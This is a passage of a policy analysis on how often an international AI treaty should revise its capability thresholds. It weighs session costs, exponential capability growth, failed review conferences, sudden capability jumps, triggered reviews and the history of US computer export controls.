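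Because the best interval between meetings varies with the square root of their cost, it also makes sense to divide the work between a full conference and a less expensive technical body that meets more often. Ten days of expert talks cost $325,400, about a twelfth of the lower estimate for an NPT conference, and the square root of 12 is about 3.5. If a full conference should meet once a year, a technical body with that cost should meet about every three and a half months, assuming the harm it deals with rises equally fast.

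In this version, a longer lag makes the treaty worse but doesn't change the best date for the next session, because rules that are already L months old when they take effect do an extra kL of harm every month on any schedule.

### When the harm grows exponentially

Steady harm is a poor description of rules that fall behind an exponential trend. It is more realistic to tie the harm to the growth itself, so that t months after the data it is

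b(2^(t/D) − 1) per month

This is zero at the start, b after one doubling, 3b after two and 7b after three. So b is the monthly harm done by rules that are one doubling out of date. With g = ln 2/D, and leaving the lag aside for now, the average total cost per month is

C/T + b(e^(gT) − 1)/(gT) − b

and it is lowest when

e^(gT)(gT − 1) + 1 = gC/b

Under this condition, waiting another month is worthwhile as long as that month's harm is below the average monthly cost so far, and the parties should meet before the harm rises above that average. T can't be isolated with ordinary algebra, but a spreadsheet can find it by trial and error. The best interval depends on the money amounts only through the ratio C/b, which is the number of months of one-doubling harm that a session costs. The table gives this interval in months.

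| Cost of a session, C/b | D = 2 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 12 months | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 60 months | 7.4 | 11.4 | 18.3 |

The growth rate affects the interval a little more here than under the square-root rule. With C/b at 12 months, halving the doubling time from 7 months to 3.5 shortens the interval by 36%. The interval rises much more slowly than the price of a session. At D = 3.6, making sessions five times as expensive lengthens the interval from 7 months to 11.4.

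Session costs cannot justify holding a conference only every three years, unless the treaty itself slows capability growth a great deal. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a three-year interval strikes the best balance between session costs and outdated rules only if the expense of one session equals the harm from 2,600 years under rules one doubling out of date. With a doubling time of 7 months, the figure is still 77 years. Some treaties with long review intervals may have other good reasons for them.

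The middle row probably overstates the cost of a session relative to the harm from outdated rules. If the full cost of a session is $30 million, a C/b of 12 months implies that rules one doubling out of date do $2.5 million of harm a month, which is very little for rules meant to prevent catastrophes. The top row is more suitable if the harm is larger.

A seven-month interval also holds up well if the parties have misjudged the growth rate. With C/b at 12 months, it costs 22% more than the ideal interval if the true doubling time is 2 months and 13% more if it is 7. At the central rate, rounding the interval to six months adds about 2% to the cost, while rounding it to twelve adds 39%, because compounding harm makes late reviews more costly than early ones.

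The harm from an outdated rule may level off once the rule stops working entirely, whereas the formula assumes that it keeps rising. Suppose the harm rises steadily for ten months and then stays constant. An update then prevents at most five months' worth of the full harm, which is half the harm a useless rule would allow over those ten months. If the cost of a session exceeds that, regular sessions are never worth holding, and the parties should accept the useless rule or repeal it. This could plausibly happen with a paperwork rule. It probably would not happen with a safeguard, because the systems it fails to restrain go on getting more capable.

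### Why this rule and the tolerance rule disagree

The lag matters again when harm grows exponentially, because harm is already higher by the time late rules take effect. The lag divides the right-hand side of the condition by 2^(L/D), which is about 3.2 for a six-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table compares the two rules with that lag, a tolerance of 10 and a C/b of 12 months.

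| Doubling time | Tolerance rule | Cost rule | Growth before replacement under the cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.6 months | 2.3 months | 17 times |
| 3.6 months | 6.0 months | 4.6 months | 7.7 times |
| 7 months | 17.3 months | 8.6 months | 4.3 times |

The last column shows why the parties disagree. A party that minimises cost treats all growth between sessions as somewhat harmful but sets no limit on it, so it accepts more when growth is fast and frequent sessions become expensive. A party with a fixed tolerance accepts up to tenfold growth at any speed, treating that much as harmless and anything beyond it as unacceptable.

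Weighing harm against the cost of meeting makes sense when officials can undo the harm by catching up later, as with a reporting duty or an inspection quota. But saving money on meetings does not justify crossing the threshold when nobody can undo the harm, as with the release of model weights.

A treaty with both a tolerance rule and a cost rule should use the shorter of the two intervals. At a doubling time of 7 months, the parties could safely wait 17 months but would save money by meeting after 9. At a doubling time of 2 months, the tolerance rule requires a meeting every 19 days. The cost rule's interval of 2.3 months would let the quantity grow 17-fold, and the expense of more frequent meetings does not justify accepting that growth. Neither rule includes the added cost of jumps.

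### Lessons from wage contracts and treaties

Economists have studied a similar choice in wage bargaining, where a union and a firm decide how long their contract should run. The standard result comes from a 1978 model by Jo Anna Gray, who argued that contracts should be longer when negotiating costs more and shorter when the future is less certain, as Rich and Tracy (2000) explain in *Uncertainty and Labor Contract Durations*. The square-root rule similarly makes the review interval longer when sessions cost more and shorter when capabilities grow faster.

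Rich and Tracy tested this on American union contracts from 1970 to 1995 that each covered at least 1,000 workers. Contracts were shorter when inflation was harder to predict, by two of the three measures they used. Uncertainty about either money or real output in the wider economy also went with shorter contracts.

A rival theory predicts the opposite for uncertainty about real output, because workers who fear a bad year may want a longer contract as insurance. Similarly, a government that does not know whether it will be ahead or behind in AI in three years might prefer to lock in today's terms, and would then have a legitimate reason to oppose frequent sessions. The evidence is split. *Extension of Labor Contracts and Optimal Backpay* (Danziger, 2006) cites earlier work in which real uncertainty lengthened contracts, contrary to what Rich and Tracy found.

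The bargainers' habits may be more useful to a treaty drafter than the sign of that effect. Among settlements reached just as the old contract ran out, 93% set a length in whole years. When one such settlement followed another, 80% kept the previous length. Rich and Tracy infer that many unions and firms want to bargain at a particular season and won't give that up for a small change in the ideal length. Diplomats also have crowded calendars, so a formula that gives 7.0 months one year and 6.4 the next will produce a meeting every six months in both years, and negotiators would gain little by arguing about the decimals.

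About a third of the same contracts linked wages to the cost of living, while fewer than 5% scheduled a date to reopen wage talks before the contract ended. The bargainers thus chose a formula about seven times as often as an extra meeting. However, AI capability has no equivalent of the official price index that both sides accept.

Danziger also points out that contracts last longer than planned. Models of contract length, including Ronald Dye's of 1985, determine a fixed duration, but the old terms usually stay in force while the parties argue about new ones. In the United States, 47% of renewals were late, with an average delay of 63 days. In the Netherlands, every renewal in the study he cites was late, by seven or eight months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows by about 50% during a 63-day delay and more than fourfold during a delay of seven and a half months, all under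 the old rules. Parties who set T at six months may therefore go longer than that before new terms take effect.

Unlike unions, states often do not know how an agreement will divide its gains until they have tried it, a problem central to Barbara Koremenos's work on treaties. In her 2001 model, as summarised in Monotonous Menagerie's blog post *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), two states choose between one long agreement and a short one that they renegotiate after seeing how it works. More uncertainty about the gains favours the short agreement, while more *noise* (variation in outcomes unrelated to the agreement) favours the long one, because the parties learn little from a short trial. Her 2005 study of a random sample of treaties also linked uncertainty to limited duration.

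Noise can make an early review of an AI treaty inconclusive. If training runs stop growing in the six months after signature, the cap may have worked, or there may have been a shortage of memory chips, and delegates meeting at that point could not tell which. Waiting reduces the error more than proportionally, because a longer period both adds data points and spreads them out. If models arrive at a steady pace and the measurement errors are independent, doubling the observation period divides the error in the fitted growth rate by about 2.8.

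But this argument is about judging the treaty, and sessions are also for updating its thresholds. The parties can see that a threshold is out of date without knowing why frontier capabilities changed. Koremenos's model also assumes that uncertainty about gains arises once and then fades, so that states can eventually settle on a permanent agreement. With AI, each generation of models brings new uncertainty. Her result supports waiting longer before judging whether the treaty as a whole has succeeded, but it gives much less support to leaving the thresholds unchanged in the meantime.

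### Hold-up

Frequent renegotiation can also discourage states from investing in compliance, because one party pays for an investment and the others claim part of the benefit when they next bargain. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

Suppose a state could spend $18 million on an inspection system that would save it $1 million a month for two years. If the rules stay fixed, it saves $24 million and the system is worth building. But suppose the parties meet after six months, see that compliance has become cheap for this state, and give it extra duties that use up half of the remaining savings. The state then saves $6 million in the first six months and $9 million over the rest of the period. The $15 million total is less than the system costs, so the state would not build it.

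Bård Harstad analysed this problem for climate agreements in *Climate Contracts* (2012). In his model, countries agree on emissions but cannot write their investments in clean technology into the contract. They invest too little when the contract is short or close to its end, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply can expect the others to demand larger cuts from it in the next contract. This seems a strong reason for long intervals, and it would apply to investment in secure data centres, chip registers and national inspectorates as much as to wind farms.

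Besides a longer contract, Harstad recommends making short contracts more ambitious, which gives countries a reason to invest anyway. He also finds that renegotiation can restore the right level of investment, provided the parties bargain from a demanding agreement that stays in force if talks fail. A country that has neglected its technology then badly needs easier terms and must make concessions to get them, while one that has invested can accept the old terms.

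For an AI treaty, this is a further argument for indexing a cap downwards and relaxing it only at a session. A state could plan its investments around the published schedule even if sessions came every six months. Sessions that renegotiated everything would cause the most hold-up. The parties could also reopen only the thresholds at most sessions, leaving in place rules that require long investments, such as building standards for data centres. However, the countries in Harstad's model are all trying to supply a common good, whereas rival AI powers might use a demanding default mainly to hurt each other.

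### Sessions that fail

We have assumed so far that every session produces new rules, but real sessions often don't. If each session independently succeeds with probability p, and sessions are held at interval T, the rules are updated every T/p on average. With a six-month interval and p = 1/2, that is an average of one update a year.

The NPT's record is discouraging. Its parties have held eleven review conferences since 1975 and agreed on a final review document at four of them, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. (In 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely without agreeing on a review.) With conferences at five-year intervals, that success rate gives an average of just under 14 years between documents. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without one (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The next is due in 2031, so the gap since 2010 will be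 at least 21 years.

The NPT remains in force without a final document, which does not amend it. According to UNIDIR's *The 2020 NPT Review Conference* (2023), such a document can show that the members share an interest in the treaty and can settle how to interpret its provisions. Failing to produce one is less damaging than failing to replace an AI threshold that has stopped working. But a final document should also be easier to agree on than a new threshold, since it changes no one's legal duties. The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", so a failed session may do harm beyond the money spent on it.

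Sessions can also be delayed. The United Nations' *The Tenth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2020) announced a conference for April 2020, but the United Nations' *Financial report* on that conference shows that the parties met in August 2022, 27 months late. United Nations records show that the 2020 meetings on biological weapons were postponed several times because of the pandemic. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 180-fold in 27 months.

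The average time between updates, T/p, understates the danger because growth compounds through a run of failed sessions. With an interval of six months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the measured quantity grows by a factor of 3.2 between sessions. If one session in five fails, the expected growth factor between updates is about 7, more than twice as much. If more than 31.5% fail, the expected value is infinite, because each further failure increases the growth by a larger factor than it reduces the probability. No real trend would continue that far, but a treaty body that reported only its average time between updates would hide the long runs of failures, which are the most dangerous cases.

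Failure changes the best interval too. In the square-root version, it becomes

T = √(2C/k × p/(2 − p))

If half the sessions fail, the interval should be 42% shorter than if every session succeeded, even though half the money spent on sessions is wasted. The extra sessions are worth paying for because each failure leaves the old rules in place for another full interval.

That advice assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, but the NPT's experience suggests that it does. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. In 2026, the United States insisted on wording about Iran that Iran rejected, according to the Arms Control Association. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference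 ends with a whimper*, concludes that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Such disputes can last for years, and if one blocks agreement for two years, parties who meet every six months may fail four times instead of once.

The voting rule probably matters more than how often the parties meet. Suppose each state has a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others. With 130 states, all of them accept it only 27% of the time. A council of 15, the size in the specimen treaty, would reach consensus 86% of the time, and a majority vote would almost never fail. Real votes are not independent, since allies move together and delegates fix problem passages beforehand, but consensus is still harder to reach with more states. Routine matters still go through. *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (United Nations,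 2026) records delegates settling the dates of the next cycle and a long list of procedural points in about twelve minutes on the last day of the 2026 conference. However, they found no consensus for a Dutch proposal to hold the next conference a year earlier, with two preparatory sessions instead of three.

A failed session also does more harm the longer the parties must wait to try again. The working group on biological weapons had used 50 days of substantive talks by August 2026 and had ten left before it was due to report to the 2027 review conference. Its chair warned that unless that conference could put some decisions into effect immediately, those decisions might have to wait for the next one, in 2032. The group's mandate, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), allows the parties to consider its report earlier at a special conference, but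 only if somebody requests one. If the parties met every six months, a decision that just missed one session would wait half a year for the next.

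## Sudden jumps in capability and the limits of any fixed interval

A company could release a model far above the capability trend a week after a review meeting. The existing rules would apply to that model until the parties met again and their new rules took effect. The tolerance formula and the cost rule both assume smooth growth, so neither accounts for such a jump.

### Jumps, changes of pace and disclosures

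People use "discontinuous" for three kinds of event, and each affects a different term in the formula T = D × log₂(F) − L.

A *jump* is a single advance far above the trend. Growth then continues at its old rate, but the jump has used up part of the tolerance factor F. Suppose the rules can withstand tenfold growth and a new model triples the measured quantity overnight. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the remaining factor of 3.3 lasts about six months instead of the twelve the parties had counted on.

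A *change of pace* alters the doubling time D, so the current interval and every later one will be wrong. The parties can allow for gradual change by planning for a range of growth rates, but a sudden change can leave them with an interval based entirely on the old rate.

In a *disclosure*, only public knowledge changes. A company reveals a model that it has been using for months, and the published capability record jumps. The parties' data were older than they thought, so the error is in the lag L. More frequent sessions would not have helped, because the delegates would still not have known about the model without inspectors inside the company.

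### How often technologies have jumped

The broadest historical evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It measures the size of a jump by the number of years of progress it represents at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

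AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including ship sizes, bridge spans and land speed records. Twenty contained at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons, clearly produced jumps of more than a century. These figures are roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to contain jumps. They found no jump of over ten years in chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018. They also found none when the neural network AlexNet transformed image recognition in 2012, although they had only two earlier years of data for comparison.

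The same study gives very different rates for jumps depending on whether they are counted per year or per data point. Century-sized breaks occurred about once in a thousand years per trend, but made up 1.4% of new data points. AI sets about seven new records a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so at 1.4% per record, a century-sized break would occur about once a decade. The rate per data point is the better guide if jumps depend on the number of attempts, which seems closer to how AI advances.

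Decades and centuries of progress are too coarse a unit for measuring sudden jumps under a treaty. Ten years of progress on Epoch AI's index would be 140 points, nearly three times the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. For parties who revise their rules every six months, a jump equal to five months of progress is already large.

AI Impacts also found that discontinuities were more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship (4.6 per trend), than in measures close to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could gin in a day (0.3 per trend). A general capability index is more like a measure of purpose, but the dangers that a treaty addresses often depend on one particular skill, which could jump while the index rose smoothly.

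Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how this happened with aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Planes then improved steadily in speed and range. When they could finally cross the Atlantic in 1919, the record speed for a crossing jumped to about four times that of the best liner, because it reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed at once. Grace thinks people tracking rocket speed and range could plausibly have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

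Attacks on software can cross a threshold in the same way. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, worked out from published security fixes how to attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks used to require considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model. The model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was ten points, or about nine months, behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index, so a treaty body that watched only the index would have had no reason to look at it. Statistics on actual attacks might not have alerted the treaty body either, because Epoch AI found that cyber incidents had been flat since the release of Claude Fable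 5 in June (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, October 8).

### The record since 2024

Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a record on its index between September 2024 and June 2026. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by 14 points a year, and no model is more than 1.7 points above it, which is six weeks of progress at that rate. This somewhat overstates the smoothness because the line was fitted to these same scores, but they show no sign of a jump within those 21 months.

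The series has a sudden jump at each end. OpenAI's o1-mini opened it with 136.6 points, compared with a previous record of 130 set twelve weeks earlier. Models without reasoning were improving by 6 points a year, so by AI Impacts' method o1-mini arrived about ten months early. Progress then became faster. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Superconductors had followed the same pattern in the 1980s, when one material broke the temperature record by a wide margin and a much faster run of records began.

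Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9, 2026 with a score of 174. The extended fitted line is at 168 on that date and reaches 174 in mid-April 2027, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's error range for the earlier Claude Fable 5 is about 3 points in each direction. If the range for Fable 5.2 is similar, its low end would still be two and a half months ahead. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but point out that it is one data point.

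Other models also beat the trend. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 169 when Fable 5.2 appeared, though the trend line does not reach that score until December, and Hong lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Early results from two companies look more like a faster pace than a single jump. If the pace has doubled, the gap between new records and the old trend will grow by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points in three months, roughly the error in a single score. The parties would therefore need about three months, half of a six-month interval, to tell a faster pace from a single jump.

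Anthropic's models have prompted a similar argument. METR's error range for Claude Mythos Preview was too wide to show how large a step the model was. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that it fits a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, but does not fit a jump alone.

The blogger nostalgebraist instead sees a change of pace. Commenting on METR's findings in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, with steady progress before and after. He suspects that the move to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes. If so, the treaty's interval needs a single correction, whereas it may need to be shortened again at every session if AI is increasingly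 speeding up its own development.

METR's results partly support each side. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance played a larger part in late 2025, when nostalgebraist says the change occurred. But METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

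### Whether automated research would break the trend

Many people who expect abrupt change think that AI will take over AI research and improve itself faster and faster. In many models of this process, the outcome depends on a number, r. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

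In the simplest case, AI does all the research and its research output is proportional to its efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer, so progress keeps slowing. In Davidson's illustrative chart, the accelerating cases rise steeply within five to eight months of automation, with computing hardware held fixed. Parties meeting every six months might hold only one session in that time.

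Estimates of r may be too high, because some new methods work better at larger scale. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and the next, a year later, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. But at the original scale the gain is only a factor of 2.5, which is the relevant figure if hardware is fixed while AI improves its own methods. Using the lower figure reduces r by about a quarter, which would change the forecast only if the first estimate was not far above 1. Davidson thinks the real effect is probably small.

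AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* judged the default chance of any particular large jump to be quite low. It considered arguments that human-level AI would be an exception and found them uncompelling, though "not decisively so". That judgement is years older than METR's evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so it is best taken as a starting point.

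### How long a jump has to wait

Since nobody can say when the next jump will come, the parties can treat jumps as random events. If they arrive independently at an average rate λ, the chance of at least one between two sessions is

1 − e^(−λT)

A jump is equally likely to fall at any point in the interval, so the average wait for the next session is T/2.

If o1-mini and Fable 5.2 both count as jumps, there were two between June 2024 and November 2026, or a little under one a year. Because this rate is based on only two events, its 95% confidence interval runs from about one jump a decade to three a year.

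| Review interval | Chance of a jump at one a decade | At one a year | At three a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 22% | 53% | 6 weeks |
| 6 months | 5% | 39% | 78% | 3 months |
| 12 months | 10% | 63% | 95% | 6 months |
| 36 months | 26% | 95% | over 99% | 18 months |

However often jumps occur, the average wait from a jump to the next session is half the time between sessions. If new rules then take three more months to come into force, the average gap between a jump and suitable rules is nine months with annual sessions and four and a half with quarterly ones. Even with weekly sessions, it would be more than three months. Jumps may also cluster, because companies copy each other's methods, so the parties could face another jump before they have dealt with the last.

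Jumps also shorten the interval that the square-root rule recommends. Suppose each one adds harm worth j a month until the next session. That costs λjT/2 a month on average, and the best interval becomes

T = √(2C/(k + λj))

In the earlier example, where C was $18 million and k was $1 million, the best interval was six months. One jump a year that does $12 million of harm a month shortens it to 4.2 months. If the harm were $96 million a month, the best interval would be two months. The interval never reaches zero, however large the harm, so a schedule alone always leaves some wait for the next review.

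### Meeting when a limit is crossed

The parties could instead agree to meet whenever a measurement crosses a set limit. Engineers face the same choice when they design automatic controls. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, analyse a quantity that drifts at random while a controller acts to keep it near zero. In a treaty, this quantity would be the gap between frontier systems and the systems the rules were written for, and a session would close it.

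If a controller resets the quantity to zero at a fixed interval h, the variance (the average squared gap from zero) is h/2, in units where the drift adds a variance of 1 per unit of time. If a triggered controller resets it only when the gap reaches a limit d in either direction, the average time between resets is d² and the variance is d²/6. When both act equally often on average (d² = h), the triggered controller has a third of the variance. A treaty body that meets on a schedule would have to meet three times as often as one that meets on a trigger to do as well. A conventional periodic controller, which spreads each correction over the interval, has 4.7 times the variance of the triggered one. *Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) also finds an advantage for triggers in a more complicated class of systems.

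A trigger has an advantage over a fixed schedule only because AI progress varies randomly. If progress were perfectly steady, capability would take the same time to reach the limit in every round, and the trigger would reproduce a fixed schedule. Triggers help most when deviations lead to larger deviations and corrections are rare, as would be the case with AI that speeds up AI research.

Åström and Bernhardsson assume, however, that the quantity moves continuously and so always reaches the limit before exceeding it. In a sudden jump, capability can go from well below the limit to far beyond what the rules can withstand. A trigger then shortens the wait for a session but cannot warn the parties.

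The basic result also assumes constant measurement, which no treaty body could manage. Åström and Bernhardsson give a formula for occasional checks. If a limit would trip once a year on average under constant measurement, checking monthly instead raises the variance by about 38%, and checking quarterly doubles it.

Economists derive a similar rule from the cost of making changes. A firm that has to pay to change its prices leaves them alone after small shocks and adjusts them after large ones. *Contract Renewal Under Uncertainty* (Andersen and Christensen, 1997) applies this to contracts that either side can reopen. If reopening costs 5% of the new price and the future is certain, the seller reopens once the market price is 5.3% above the contract price, and the buyer once it is 4.8% below. Uncertainty makes both sides wait for larger changes, because the market price may move back and make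 reopening unnecessary.

That reason for waiting is weak for AI, since the frontier rarely moves backwards. They also find that each side reopens the contract too readily because it ignores the costs it imposes on the other, and this result is more relevant. By the same logic, a treaty that let any single state call a session might have too many sessions. If calling one required a majority, states that gained from an outdated rule could block it. A trigger tied to a measurement avoids both problems, provided the parties accept the measurement.

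### When the trigger fails to fire

Anthropic's own policy shows how hard that can be. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra explains that the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's public risk report of August estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low,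 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in its stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks, based on the published evidence, that it already has.

Anthropic, METR's reviewers and Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thus reached different conclusions about where the company stood. According to Lorica, estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so evidence of this quality could support either side of a dispute about a threshold of 2. METR's team also needed 11 weeks to reach its estimate.

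A trigger can also be tied to the wrong event. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report, from February, for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully. If that happened, a session triggered only by full automation would come too late. The February report also relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and because people find such effects hard to judge.

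Even with a good measure, the parties have to choose between false alarms and missed jumps. Suppose they meet whenever a record-setting model scores at least 3 points above the trend on Epoch AI's index. With an error range like Fable 5's and seven records a year, random error alone would cause a false alarm about every two years, but this threshold would catch 94% of 6-point jumps. A 6-point threshold would almost eliminate false alarms but miss half of those jumps. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the trend is known exactly.

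The method in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) would help because it gives better-justified error ranges and the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, it gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A treaty could set a minimum probability for a trigger to count. But Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve, and no statistical method can detect a model that its developer keeps hidden.

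### Dates and margins

If a trigger has not fired, there may have been no jump in capability, or the measure may have failed to detect one. Delegates who meet on a fixed date can find out which, and replace the measure if it no longer works. They can meet without anyone first having to prove that a jump has occurred. They can also deal with changes the measure was not designed to detect, such as a shift from using computing power to train models towards using more of it to run them.

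Scheduled and triggered reviews work better together. Suppose the parties meet once a year and also after any jump that the trigger detects, with 11 weeks for the assessment and two weeks' notice before each triggered session. If the trigger detects half of all jumps, the average wait between a jump and the next session falls from 6 months to 4.3. A schedule alone would need a session about every eight and a half months to match that. If the trigger detected every jump, the average wait would fall to 2.6 months.

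Where the parties can't act quickly enough, they can write rules with a larger safety margin. A trigger needs this margin because the frontier keeps advancing between the trigger and the date new rules take effect. If that lag is six months and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the measured quantity grows 3.2-fold in the meantime. Rules that can withstand tenfold growth therefore need a trigger at about 3.2-fold growth. If the doubling time fell to 2 months, the trigger would have to be at 1.25-fold growth, which is too small to distinguish from measurement error.

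Sudden jumps in capability require a further margin, which is easiest to calculate in months. A jump worth five months of ordinary progress shortens the longest acceptable interval by five months. With a tolerance of 10, a doubling time of 3.6 months and a lag of six months, the interval would fall from six months to one. To keep the six-month interval, the parties would need rules that could withstand about 26-fold growth. A cap on training compute would have to start 2.6 times lower.

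The margin burdens the parties whether or not a jump comes, because stricter rules also block harmless projects. No margin can cover every possible jump, either. Before 1945, the best explosives were about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. A cap low enough to absorb a jump that large would amount to a ban.

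## How earlier rules tied to computing growth kept up

From 1996, the United States required exporters to get a licence to sell computers above a set speed to China, Russia or India. Computers kept getting faster, so officials had to decide how often to raise the limit. Over ten years they ran into most of the problems that a treaty's review schedule could have. The EU, two AI companies and the International AI Safety Report have since faced versions of the same task.

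### US controls on high-performance computers

The rule measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a computer's design using a fixed formula. The Commerce Department set the level at 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994, as McLoughlin and Fergusson recount in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). From January 1996, the level depended on the destination. For a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, it was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for other buyers.

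By February 2000, the microprocessors in ordinary personal computers were eight times as fast as when these levels took effect, according to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000). That is three doublings in four years, or one every 16 months. The table uses that pace to count the doublings between revisions. It lists the lower of the two levels until August 2000, when officials merged them.

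| Revision | Level (MTOPS) | Months since the last | Doublings of chip speed | Rise in the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 (in force) | 2,000 | | | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 41 | 2.6 | 3.3 times |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 7 | 0.4 | 1.9 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.2 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 5 | 0.3 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 12 | 0.7 | 2.2 times |
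| February 2006 | New unit | 49 | 3.1 | |

The 3.1 in the last row is probably too high. A fast Pentium III chip ran at about 1,700 MTOPS in late 1999, and new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000, which suggests a doubling time of 20 months or more by then.

The first gap was too long. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, had advised a review at least every twelve months and warned that the government tended to put reviews off until industry applied enough pressure. The next revision took 41 months. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *Export Controls* (1999) that by October 1999 single processors from Motorola and AMD exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS level that still applied to military buyers. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) cited an industry estimate that computers this fast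 would soon be available in the tens of thousands.

The true gap was even longer, because a rule depends on data collected before it takes effect. Goodman and colleagues used data from mid-1995, and the 2,000 MTOPS level for military buyers stayed in force until January 2000. By then the data were 55 months old, and chips had become about eleven times as fast.

Meanwhile, the outdated rule created work for exporters and officials. From late 1997, exporters also had to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries. By August 1999, officials had approved 4,092 such exports, only 141 of which had needed a licence.

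### A six-month wait and a six-month review

The same 1997 law slowed every later correction, because an increase in the notification level took effect only 180 days after the President had justified it to Congress. Clinton (1999), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, called this delay too long for such a fast-moving industry and asked for 30 days instead. He also ordered his officials to review the levels every six months.

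They kept to that schedule for three rounds, but the notification level never caught up:

- The 6,500 level took effect on January 23, 2000. Nine days later, the White House announced its replacement.
- The replacement, 12,500, took effect on August 14, 2000, eleven days after the White House had announced a higher one.
- That one, 28,000, was due to take effect on February 26, 2001. The White House announced the next, 85,000, on January 10.

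Because the wait was as long as the interval between revisions, each level had already been superseded, or was about to be, when it became law. Officials had aimed for levels that would remain suitable for at least six months, and the wait used up all of that time. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days, not counting days after its final adjournment of the term.

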